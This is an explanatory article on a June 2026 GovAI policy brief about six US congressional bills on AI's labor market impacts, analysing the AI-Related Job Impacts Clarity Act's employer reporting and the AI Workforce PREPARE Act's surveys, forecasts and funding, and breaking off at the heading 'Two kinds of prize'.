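# The GovAI Brief on Six Congressional Bills About AI and Jobs

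## The brief, its six bills and the law they build on

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* is a policy brief that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group, published in June 2026. In it, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning describe six bills about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs that members of the US Congress introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026, and ask whether they would work. One bill would make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the government, another would give employers a tax credit for teaching staff to use AI, and a third would set up a commission to study the problem as a whole. None of the six had become law by August 2026.

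Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and the group became an independent nonprofit in 2021. By its own description, GovAI works mainly on threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, but it also supports research on a "broader array" of risks that includes unemployment and inequality. Labor policy is therefore something of a side topic for GovAI, though not for Manning. GovAI's *Sam Manning* page lists earlier research at OpenAI, work on a randomized trial of a guaranteed income, and the paper "GPTs are GPTs", which estimates AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work language models could do or assist with (not how many jobs will disappear). The page also features a post on "automation evaluations", a new line of research that tries to predict which work AI will change. One of the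 six bills would award prize money for similar tests, so Manning has a research interest in what it would fund.

To make the list, a bill had to fall inside the one-year window and "explicitly aim to assess or address AI's labor market impacts". The word "explicitly" excludes general job-training law, which involves far more spending than anything on the list. It is presumably also why the list omits the AI for Main Street Act, which would have small business development centers train firms to adopt AI. That bill passed the House in January 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's running list, puts it under the same employment heading as four of the brief's six bills.

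Lawmakers have proposed more legislation since the period the brief covers. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would change how employers handle layoffs, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. In October Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The six bills are best read as a first batch, and GovAI calls them "first steps".

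Mittal and Manning find two priorities in that batch: better data on how AI is affecting the workforce, and support for training, including pilots and program evaluations. The commission bill fits neither, because it would produce recommendations on training, unemployment insurance and taxes but wouldn't collect employer data or provide training. Still, most of the bills' text concerns data and training, which also come first among the four policy areas in a report on the same subject from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025).

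Mittal and Manning have a doubt about each priority. They are unsure whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilots, grants and tax credits can grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive faster or hit harder than those of past technologies. They see a risk of wasting money on job losses that never come, but also of leaving workers without help if the losses do come.

### The bills and who sponsors them

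Not all six bills are bipartisan. GovAI's summary uses the word "bipartisan" only for concern in Congress about AI and work, and it doesn't identify the bills' sponsors.

Four of the six bills have sponsors from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) (the Clarity Act) with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. AIP's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a bill page from the American Institute of Physics, lists two Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, and a Democrat leads the House version. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act has a Republican lead sponsor, Jim Banks of Indiana, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a "bipartisan pair of senators" pressing for the data. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, leads the AI Workforce Training Act, which also has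 Republican support. The Economy of the Future Commission Act is the most evenly balanced, with one Republican and one Democrat leading it in each chamber. Warner and Mike Rounds of South Dakota lead the Senate version, and MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI, US Jobs* names Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, both of California, as the House leads.

Only Democrats introduced the other two. Lisa Blunt Rochester, Mazie Hirono and Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* (2025), and Emanuel Cleaver of Missouri is the only member named on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* (2025). Dick Durbin and Raphael Warnock introduced the U.S. Senate's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026* (2026). A day later Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of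 Representatives' *Investing in Tomorrow’s Workforce Act of 2026* (2026) with no cosponsors. These were the sponsors on the day each bill was introduced, and other members can add their names later.

| Bill | Numbers | First introduced | Sponsors by party | Main instrument, and money where the bill sets a figure for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | S. 3108, H.R. 9352 | 5 November 2025 | Senate: Hawley (R), Warner (D). House: Horsford (D) | Quarterly reports from employers on AI-related job changes |
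| Workforce of the Future Act of 2025 | S. 3319, H.R. 6621 | 3 December 2025 | Senate: Blunt Rochester, Hirono, Schiff (all D). House: Cleaver (D) | Federal reports; grants for technology education and for training in affected industries |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | S. 3339 | December 2025 | Banks (R), with Democratic support | Surveys, forecasts and prize competitions, one of them with $7 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 |
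| AI Workforce Training Act | H.R. 7576 | February 2026 | Gottheimer (D), with Republican support | Tax credit for 30% of training costs, up to $2,500 per employee per year |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026 | S. 3877, H.R. 7585 | 12 February 2026 | Senate: Durbin, Warnock (both D). House: Schneider (D) | Retraining pilots |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026 | S. 4046, H.R. 8345 | 11 March 2026 | Senate: Warner (D), Rounds (R). House: Obernolte (R), Jacobs (D) | Commission in the legislative branch, with reports after 7 and 13 months |

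By 15 March 2026, the end of the period the brief covers, only two of the six bills had versions in both chambers, and they were the two without Republican sponsors. The House version of the commission bill followed in April, according to MeriTalk's *Economy of the Future Commission Act* (2026) page. Steven Horsford's House version of the Clarity Act has a higher bill number than that one, so it was introduced later.

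### How a bill moves, and when these six expire

Party matters because committee chairs come from the majority party and largely decide whether a bill gets a hearing. In this Congress, Republicans hold the majority in both chambers. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee in charge of the subject. The Clarity Act, the Workforce of the Future Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act all went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Schneider's bill went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. If a bill gets a hearing, the next step is a markup, a session in which committee members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber, but most bills never get that far.

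A bill that reaches the House floor needs a simple majority to pass. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and neither party has 60. Both chambers must then pass identical text before the president can sign it. A companion bill, a matching version in the other chamber, lets both chambers start work at the same time, but they must still complete all of these steps.

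On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's tracker still listed five of the six bills as "Introduced" (the Clarity, PREPARE, Workforce of the Future, AI Workforce Training and Economy of the Future Commission Acts). A bill keeps that label through hearings, so the label doesn't show some of the progress. A Senate subcommittee heard witnesses on the PREPARE Act in July, in a session that Senator Jim Banks (2026) publicized on his website. The tracker's section for enacted AI laws has one entry, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual sexual images.

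A small bill can also pass if leaders fold it into a larger one. Steptoe's tracker records no separate House vote on the SAFE BOTs Act, a bill on chatbots and children, but the House passed its text in June 2026 as part of a wider package on children's online safety. A training bill would fit most naturally into a bill to renew federal job-training law. Tim Walberg introduced such a bill in April 2026, and his committee has approved it, according to USC UCEDD's *H.R.8210*.

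The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it gets a new number, starts again in committee and needs its cosponsors to sign on again. The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would also need a new lead sponsor in the Senate, because Durbin did not run for re-election in 2026.

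Even a bill that becomes law may not come with money. An *authorization* permits Congress to spend up to some sum on a program, but the cash comes from an *appropriation*, a separate and usually annual law. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized, and sometimes nothing. The PREPARE Act, for example, would authorize $7 million, which Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports is for a competition to build tests of how well AI can automate or augment tasks. The figure covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, the first of which ended on 30 September 2026.

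The AI Workforce Training Act instead offers employers a tax credit, which needs no annual appropriation because the government funds it by collecting less tax from those who claim it. The cost depends on how many employers claim the credit, and Congress doesn't have to revisit it each year.

### The law already in place

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA) is the main federal law on job training and employment services. Congress can keep funding programs after their authorization expires, and it has done so for WIOA's programs since the end of fiscal year 2020.

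The Labor Department divides most of the training money among the states by formula, with separate funds for adults, young people and dislocated workers. The states pass most of it on to local workforce boards. The boards oversee American Job Centers, where job seekers can get help looking for work. If staff agree that they need new skills, they can also get funding for a course from a provider on the state's list. States received about $1.1 billion for dislocated workers alone in fiscal year 2024. Other parts of WIOA pay for adult education and for vocational rehabilitation of people with disabilities.

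A dislocated worker is, broadly, someone who has lost or is about to lose a job through a layoff or closure, whatever the cause. A claims processor replaced by software qualifies on the same terms as one whose employer lost a big contract, so WIOA already covers people who lose their jobs to AI, without requiring proof that AI was responsible. But Congress can't use it to find out how many such people there are. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* relies on this existing system, and its purposes include informing reforms to the way the government makes training grants.

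The second law the bills build on is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (the WARN Act), which requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. It covers employers with 100 or more workers, not counting part-timers and recent hires. It also covers employers with 100 or more workers, including those two groups, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, excluding overtime. The employer must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government. The state can then send a "rapid response" team under WIOA to help workers before their last day.

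The thresholds for the layoffs themselves are fiddlier:

- A plant closing counts if a site, or a unit within it, shuts down and at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs within 30 days.
- A mass layoff counts if at least 500 full-time workers at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the full-time staff there.

If an office of 200 full-time workers lays off 60 of them without closing a unit, the employer owes no notice under federal law, because 30% is just under a third of the workforce. It would owe notice if it laid off 70. A company that cuts 40 people at each of ten separate offices may also owe no notice, even though it has laid off 400 workers in total. The law doesn't apply when a company simply stops hiring junior staff. An ordinary WARN notice also doesn't have to give the reason for the layoff. No federal agency enforces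 the act, so workers who get no notice have to sue, and can recover up to 60 days of pay and benefits. WARN notices are therefore a useful early warning of big layoffs but a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, which could well come through small cuts and unfilled posts.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, produces the official monthly jobs figures. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau carries out for BLS. Payroll counts come from a much larger survey of employers, and another employer survey tracks openings, hires, quits and layoffs. BLS also publishes ten-year projections of employment by occupation. These numbers show clearly when employment in an industry has fallen, but the monthly employer surveys don't record why. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers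 about artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide to the federal data, warns of a precedent in which trade and earlier technologies displaced millions of workers over five decades, and the data and policies for responding "proved inadequate".

The BLS's Mass Layoff Statistics program interviewed employers about the reasons for their large layoffs until budget cuts ended it in 2013. The Clarity Act would bring back a narrower version of the question. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, employers would tell the Labor Department each quarter how many layoffs, hires, retrainings and unfilled positions were "substantially" due to AI, and the department would publish the results on the BLS website.

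## The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act: quarterly reports from employers

The Clarity Act is short, and most of it concerns a single report. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer covered by the bill would have to tell the Labor Department about any "artificial intelligence-related job impact" it had experienced in the United States. The U.S. Senate text lists four numbers to include:

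- **Layoffs:** people laid off, if the layoff is substantially due to AI replacing or automating the work they did.
- **Hires:** people hired substantially due to the "incorporation" of AI.
- **Unfilled posts:** positions that someone held at some point in the prior quarter and that the employer has decided not to fill, substantially because AI has taken over the work.
- **Retraining:** people the employer is retraining, or helping to retrain, for a reason substantially due to AI.

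The Secretary of Labor could add other questions about AI and jobs. Employers would also include NAICS codes, which the government uses to classify businesses by industry. The codes describe what a business does, not what each worker does. A bank that laid off programmers would therefore probably report them under banking. None of the required items covers occupation, age, pay or location, which an official would need to know to decide whom to retrain, and where.

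BLS would run the system. It would have until 60 days after the end of the quarter to publish a summary on its website, along with the underlying data, and to send the summary to Congress. If employers file on the last permitted day, that leaves BLS 30 days to check and tabulate everything. The summary for the final quarter would also cover the whole year. Every other quarter, BLS would add an analysis of the "net impact" over the last two quarters, drawing on any other relevant data it has. (American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* calls these analyses "biennial", but the bill provides for two a year.)

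Employers might not need a new form, because BLS could add the questions to one of its own surveys or a Census Bureau survey and let employers comply by answering it. That would be cheaper for everyone, but most existing surveys go to only a sample of employers. Every covered employer would owe a report, so those outside the sample would have to file some other way. BLS also normally promises survey respondents confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to publish the underlying data. The bill requires confidentiality procedures for private companies but not for listed ones. It is therefore unclear whether the public would learn that a particular listed company had laid off 100 people because of AI, which may be the most important question about the bill for employers.

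### Who would have to report

Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025), in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, describes the bill as covering "major companies" and federal agencies. But the text has no size threshold for companies listed on a stock exchange, so a listed biotech firm with 15 employees would have to file. State and local governments would not have to file, because the bill's definition of "agency" covers only federal bodies.

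Private companies would not have to report at first. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Labor would have to consult the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Treasury, take public comments, and write a rule on which private companies to include. In the rule, the Secretary would have to identify categories of private company that have a significant workforce, value or effect on employment, and keep the reporting proportionate to a company's size. The Secretary would choose the thresholds, which could be based on headcount, revenue or industry.

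A Labor Secretary couldn't exclude private companies altogether, but could set criteria so strict that few of them would have to report. *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?* (Urwin, 2025) notes that the bill could conflict with President Trump's pro-AI agenda, and if it passed during his term, his Labor Secretary would write the rule.

The definitions also seem to leave out some large companies that are unlisted but file reports with the SEC. The rule can cover a private company only if it is unlisted and doesn't have to file those reports. Publix, a supermarket chain with more than 250,000 workers, sells its shares only to employees and directors, yet it files annual reports with the SEC. It appears to be neither "publicly-traded" nor "non-publicly-traded" under the bill, so it would never have to report its AI-related job impacts. This looks like a drafting mistake that a short amendment would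 fix.

### A worked example

Suppose a listed retailer adopts an AI system that answers customers' questions. Between April and June, it lays off 100 support agents, decides not to refill 300 vacated support jobs, hires 40 engineers to run the system and retrains 500 other staff to work with it. Its report is due by 30 July, and BLS must publish by 29 August.

| What the retailer did | Where it goes in the report | Number |
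|---|---|---|
| Laid off support agents | Layoffs | 100 |
| Left vacated support posts empty | Unfilled posts | 300, if someone held each post between January and March |
| Hired engineers to run the system | Hires | 40 |
| Retrained staff to use the system | Retraining | 500 |

The retailer now has 360 fewer filled posts than if it had kept the 100 agents, refilled the 300 posts and hired no engineers. Counting only layoffs would give a loss of 100. The bill's count of unfilled posts is a strength, since companies can shrink a department a long way without laying anyone off.

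If 50 of the 300 agents who left had gone before New Year, the count would drop to 250, because nobody would have held those 50 posts in the January-to-March quarter. A company could therefore keep AI-related vacancies out of its report by freezing recruitment for a few months before deciding to abolish the posts.

The same job could also be counted twice. The 100 agents the retailer laid off held their posts in the previous quarter, and the retailer has decided not to fill those posts because AI now does the work. Read literally, the bill would count them under unfilled posts as well as layoffs, bringing the number of unfilled posts to 400. Adding the two lines together would then give 500 lost jobs instead of 400.

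Retraining has a similar problem. The bill covers people whom the employer "is retraining", so a course that runs from April to December would put the same 500 people in three quarterly reports. If BLS added up the quarters for its annual summary, it would show 1,500. BLS could resolve all of this in its instructions to employers but would have to do so before the first reports came in, and the bill doesn't give employers or BLS a grace period.

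### What the counts would miss

Suppose the retailer had also planned to add 60 support posts the following year but never creates them because of the new system. The report wouldn't include those posts, because an unfilled post counts only if someone recently held it. This omission is serious because a lack of new openings hurts first-time job seekers most. At a Senate hearing that Roll Call covered in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said the data on young workers in the most AI-exposed fields were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, so AI might not be the cause.

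Suppose the retailer also used 200 agents at an outside call center and ends that contract. The retailer never employed those agents, so it has no layoffs to report for them. If the call center company lays them off, it would report the layoffs only if the bill covers the company and the company attributes them to AI rather than to the loss of a client. If the call center is in Manila, the bill doesn't apply to those jobs.

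The four counts also leave out cuts in hours or pay, and job losses at a rival that shrinks because it can't match the retailer's prices. An agent who takes a buyout may not count as "laid off", a term the bill doesn't define, but the empty post would count as unfilled.

The Secretary could close some of these gaps by adding questions, since the bill requires employers to disclose "any" AI-related job impact and presents the four numbers as examples. A question about canceled contracts would be easy to write, but one about jobs a company would have created if AI didn't exist would be much harder to answer accurately, because the company may never have worked out the number.

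### No penalty, no definition and no money

The bill would require companies to report, but it sets no penalty for filing late or not at all. It is already a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, so a company that invented its numbers could be prosecuted. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had lied about whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI, because the bill doesn't define the phrase.

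The bill doesn't define "substantially due," and that could change the totals a lot. Suppose the retailer's AI system handles 40% of customer questions, and sales have also fallen. The retailer might report none of its 100 layoffs if the phrase means that AI was the main cause, or all of them if it means that AI was a considerable part of the cause. Two companies that made the same cuts for the same reasons could therefore file opposite answers in good faith.

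Even a careful reader can misread the phrase. Workplace Privacy Report, a blog from the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, describes the layoff item as covering cases in which the number of people laid off "has substantially increased due to AI". In the bill, "substantially" describes how far AI caused the layoffs, not how much they rose. A company that laid off five people every quarter because of AI would have to report them under the bill, but after reading the blog it might think it didn't have to.

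The bill doesn't authorize any money. The American Action Forum tracker lists "no direct appropriations", and some machine-generated summaries state a sum that isn't in the text. BLS would have to collect reports from several thousand listed companies and every federal agency, follow up with those that didn't reply, and write up to six reports a year from its existing budget unless Congress gave it more. The lack of money is a practical weakness, because budget cuts have already ended one BLS program, Mass Layoff Statistics.

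### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Hawley and Warner argue that Congress needs to know how AI is affecting jobs before it can decide how to respond. Hawley, who puts more weight on the danger, cited experts in the bill's press release who think AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* traces that forecast to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. KCUR's *Missouri Sen. Josh Hawley sponsors bill to track layoffs from artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a much milder Goldman Sachs estimate that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if AI use spread further through the economy. With forecasts this far apart, even rough official numbers would be useful.

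The best-known figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Its count of AI-related cuts for 2025 was just over 17,000 at the end of September, according to CIO Dive. By the end of October it was roughly 48,000, so October accounted for almost two thirds of the total to that point. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that the count for 2026 had reached 142,393, or 21% of all cuts, by the end of November.

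A count like this depends on which employers choose to mention AI when they announce cuts. The Clarity Act would improve on it by asking every listed company the same questions each quarter and by counting hires and retraining as well as losses. MacKenzie's *New AI Bill Gathers Data on AI's Jobs Impact* quotes Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the bill addresses "a very real problem". Oliver Roberts, who co-directs an AI program at Washington University's law school, told KCUR that the bill wouldn't stop companies from adopting AI but would help Congress track the results.

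The answers would still come from the companies, which may not answer candidly. In WTOP's *What kind of impact is AI having on jobs right now?* (2026), Warner calls the existing evidence "almost all anecdotal" and says that what chief executives tell him in private is "very different than what they say publicly". If he's right, companies are likely to repeat their public statements in reports they know BLS will publish. WTOP also notes that companies sometimes blame AI for their own business mistakes, so the reports could overstate AI's effect on jobs as well as understate it.

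Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told CIO Dive that the bill was "a scarlet letter" because companies that reported AI-related job losses would come under attack. He also objected to the work of deciding whether AI was fully or only partly responsible for each loss. The risk of attack depends heavily on whether BLS names companies. If it published only industry totals, companies would have less to fear from reporting honestly, but journalists and unions couldn't check a company's figures against what they knew of its layoffs.

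Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was much more positive. She told CIO Dive that the bill was "definitely a step in the right direction", partly because it would count jobs that AI creates as well as jobs it removes. She also hoped the senators would say more about how to define both before they introduced the bill, but they introduced it without doing so.

The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*, a May 2026 alert from a business research group, advises companies to start documenting now where they use AI, how it affects staffing decisions and what they assume when they attribute a job change to it. This would make each company's reports more consistent from one quarter to the next, though not necessarily consistent with other companies' reports.

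### Where the bill stands

The Clarity Act was still at the "Introduced" stage in August 2026. The senators who led the July hearing on AI and work promoted the PREPARE Act there instead.

Hawley and Warner have also sought data on AI's job impacts without a new law. In March 2026 they and seven other senators wrote to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau. The letter is reproduced in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Its recommendations include adding questions to the monthly BLS survey of job openings and turnover about how many hires, job postings and layoffs are "directly related" to a business's use of AI. It also recommends collecting the occupations and wages of people who start or leave jobs, which the Clarity Act doesn't require.

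The letter can't compel the agencies to act, but it cites a statement that Congress attached to its 2026 spending law, encouraging BLS to study job loss, creation and displacement from AI. Adding questions to the survey would give Congress a fair part of what the Clarity Act is meant to provide. The survey would cover private companies from the start, and because it uses a sample, it wouldn't require a report from every listed firm.

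New York may require such reports before Congress does. By August 2026, its legislature had sent the governor a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) calls the bill the first of its kind in the country.

### Warner's voluntary alternative

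On 30 April 2026, less than six months after the Clarity Act, Warner introduced another bill on AI and work with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) falls outside the brief's one-year window. It would let AI companies and their large customers voluntarily give the Labor Department data on how people use AI.

The data would show what share of AI use goes to broad types of task, such as writing, coding or translation, and how that share varies by place and age group and over time. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, and a company's first submission could go back two years. BLS would combine the submissions in a public database that doesn't identify the companies, and the Labor Department would report to Congress once a year. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* notes that agencies couldn't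 treat a company less favorably for declining to take part. Although participation is voluntary, this bill has an enforcement clause, which the compulsory bill lacks. It would let the Secretary seek a court order against a company that knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data.

The two bills would collect very different data about the same retailer. Under the Clarity Act, the retailer would report its 100 layoffs, 300 unfilled posts, 40 hires and 500 people in retraining to BLS. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the retailer's AI supplier might report that customer-service tasks made up a growing share of use in the retailer's state. The supplier might not report even that, because the bill bars companies from submitting data that their contracts keep confidential. Large business customers often insist on confidentiality, so the data could be thinnest where AI is most likely to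 replace staff. The bill also excludes AI systems that a company builds mainly for its own use.

Warner's public explanation for the Warner-Budd bill is that everyone needs accurate and timely information to prepare for a changing labor market (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers*). That would justify the Clarity Act just as well. The press release doesn't explain why the Warner-Budd bill is voluntary, but three things help explain it.

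*Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, takes a different view of what AI is doing. It says AI is "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs", and the bill's findings make the same point. If that is right, data on tasks would show changes that a count of layoffs would miss. Warner sounded more alarmed in March, when he told WTOP he was "terrified" about job losses over the next five years.

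Access to data probably mattered too. The March letter said that federal statistics on AI lagged "significantly" behind private ones and suggested that the agencies work with outside organizations. AI companies have detailed records of what people use their products for, and the bill would give them a standard way to share some of that information with the government. But FedScoop reports that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, who found no effect of AI on employment in a 2025 study, described the data they had from AI companies as imperfect.

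The last factor is industry support. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all endorsed the voluntary bill, as did the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The Conference Board thinks that compulsory proposals like the Clarity Act probably worry businesses more, because they focus on job losses and would make employers say what caused them. A bill that AI companies support has a better chance of passing, and the voluntary bill would need their cooperation to produce any data.

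Warner doesn't seem to see the new voluntary bill as a replacement for the Clarity Act. The April press release mentions the Clarity Act among his other work, and *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), published in July, refers to it without naming it. The voluntary bill would also help with one of the Clarity Act's gaps by setting up a working group to improve public data that combine workers' ages with their occupations. Those data could reveal a drop in junior hiring without any company having to say that AI was the reason.

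## The AI Workforce PREPARE Act: surveys, forecasts and layoff notices

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) has the same aim as the Clarity Act's quarterly employer reports, but it leaves most of the work to federal agencies. They would add questions to surveys, hire experts, run prize competitions and forecast employment in particular occupations. Employers' only new duty would be to mention AI in some layoff notices.

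Jim Banks introduced the bill on 3 December 2025 with Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and two Democrats, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and John Hickenlooper of Colorado. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, joined them on 10 March 2026, according to U.S. Senate records. Banks complained at a hearing on the bill in July 2026 that labor statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing", Roll Call reports.

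### What the bill would set up, and the cost

AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill's text in an archive of AI policy documents, contains ten funding authorizations totaling $53.5 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030.

| Instrument | Who would run it | Main deadlines after enactment | New money authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments and expert workshops | Labor Department | 45 days for the call for comments, 180 days for the first workshop | $2 million |
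| Up to 20 expert hires | Labor Department | 1 year for the first annual report on the hires | $6 million |
| AI Workforce Research Hub | Labor Department | 90 days | None |
| Data on moves between occupations | Census Bureau | 18 months | None |
| Report on researchers' access to federal records | BLS | 1 year | None |
| Prizes for automation benchmarks | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 270 days | $7 million |
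| Voluntary data-sharing by companies | BLS | 2 years for a report to Congress | $7 million |
| AI questions in federal surveys | Census Bureau and BLS | 1 year | None |
| AI statements in layoff notices | Employers, with Labor Department guidance | 300 days for the guidance, 1 year for the notices | None |
| Forecasts for at least 15 occupations | BLS or another body | About 14 months | $18 million |
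| Forecasting prizes | National Science Foundation (NSF) | 3 years for a report on how well they work | $6 million |
| Report on using the data in training grants | Labor Department | 2 years | $0.5 million |
| Study of a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program | Labor Department | 1 year to arrange the study, 2 years to publish it | $1 million |
| Use of forecasts in state lists of in-demand occupations | States and local boards | 1 year | $3 million |
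| Common data standards | Labor Department | 1 year | $3 million |
| **Total** | | | **$53.5 million** |

Spread over five years, that is $10.7 million a year, or about 1% of what states received for dislocated workers in fiscal year 2024.

The bill rules out new money for the research hub, the data on job moves, the report on researchers' access and the survey questions. The section on layoff notices doesn't mention money. The hub could spend funds that Congress has already provided for training programs, so the Labor Department could study displaced workers with money meant for retraining them. The lack of new money is more worrying for the survey questions, because agencies have to test new questions and pay for longer interviews, and these surveys would reach far more employers and workers than anything else in the bill.

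### Surveys that ask about AI

The agencies would have a year to add or improve AI questions in five surveys. The Census Bureau would change its Annual Business Survey, its Business Trends and Outlook Survey of firms, and the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. BLS would change its Occupational Requirements Survey and the American Time Use Survey. The questions would cover what kinds of AI people use, how often and for which tasks, and whether AI has changed the skills they need or the work they produce.

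The list doesn't include the monthly survey of job openings and turnover. In their March 2026 letter, Hawley, Warner and seven other senators asked for AI questions in that survey.

Small changes in survey wording can change the answers a lot. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, her written testimony for the July hearing, cites a Census Bureau survey that asked firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. Estimates of how many businesses used AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, depending on the data and the definition. The bill would let the two agencies narrow the definition of AI for their surveys, for example to language models. They would have to consult each other and aim for consistency where feasible, but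 they wouldn't have to use the same definition.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to check firms' answers against what the firms do. About 95% of firms that use AI report no change in their total employment, according to Palagashvili, but agencies don't routinely link those answers to records of hiring, departures and pay. She wants Congress to direct them to do so. Statisticians could then compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't, without asking any employer whether AI caused a layoff. The comparison wouldn't show whether AI caused any difference, since fast-growing firms may also be the first to adopt AI, but it would be much better evidence than survey answers alone.

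### Job moves, expert hires and company data

The Census Bureau already publishes data on how workers move between jobs, but with little detail on their occupations. Under the bill, it would run a pilot that tracks moves into and out of at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. It could combine federal records with payroll data that companies volunteer, or work with states that add job titles to their wage records. The first results would be due in 18 months, and the pilot would end after four years. The bureau could instead publish a report explaining the obstacles if it decided that the data were impractical to produce or would cost much more than they were worth. That seems fairly likely, since the pilot would get no new money.

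That would be a loss, because these data could show whether a laid-off customer service agent found a better job, a worse one or none at all. At the July hearing, Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that promotes hiring by skills, said that much of the existing data on job moves reaches researchers two to three years late. In Rev's transcript of the session, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*, Heck also describes an analysis of 130 million job changes over ten years. He and his colleagues identified "gateway jobs", such as customer service, in which people learn skills that lead to better-paid work. Half of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure are gateway jobs.

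The AI Workforce Research Hub would publish regular analyses and work through scenarios for different levels of AI impact. It could borrow staff from other agencies, states and private companies, including, in principle, AI companies. The sponsors present the hub as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI’s Impact*, 2025). This framing may help win support from a Republican administration.

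The Labor Department could also hire up to 20 AI and data experts at a time, outside the normal civil service process, for two years each with a possible two-year extension. Their total pay could go as high as the Vice President's. If each expert cost $200,000 a year, the $6 million would pay for only seven or eight people over the four years in which the department could make these appointments.

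Companies that build or use AI could voluntarily give BLS anonymized data on AI use at work. BLS could use the data only for statistics, and the government couldn't use them for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. A public list would name the participants that agreed to appear on it. This is close to the voluntary database that Warner and Budd proposed five months later. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center at Indiana University, calls it a reasonable start in *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026), but expects the companies that volunteer to differ from those that don't. The bill already tells the Labor Department to look for this kind of bias and reduce it. Rogers would also require the department to check the data against independent records before they influence any training funding.

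Rogers also calls better researcher access to federal data one of the bill's most consequential provisions. The sponsors say in their press release that the bill would "increase" that access, but it would only require BLS to collect proposals for secure remote access and report on them within a year. Congress or the agencies would still have to act on the report.

### Two kinds of prize

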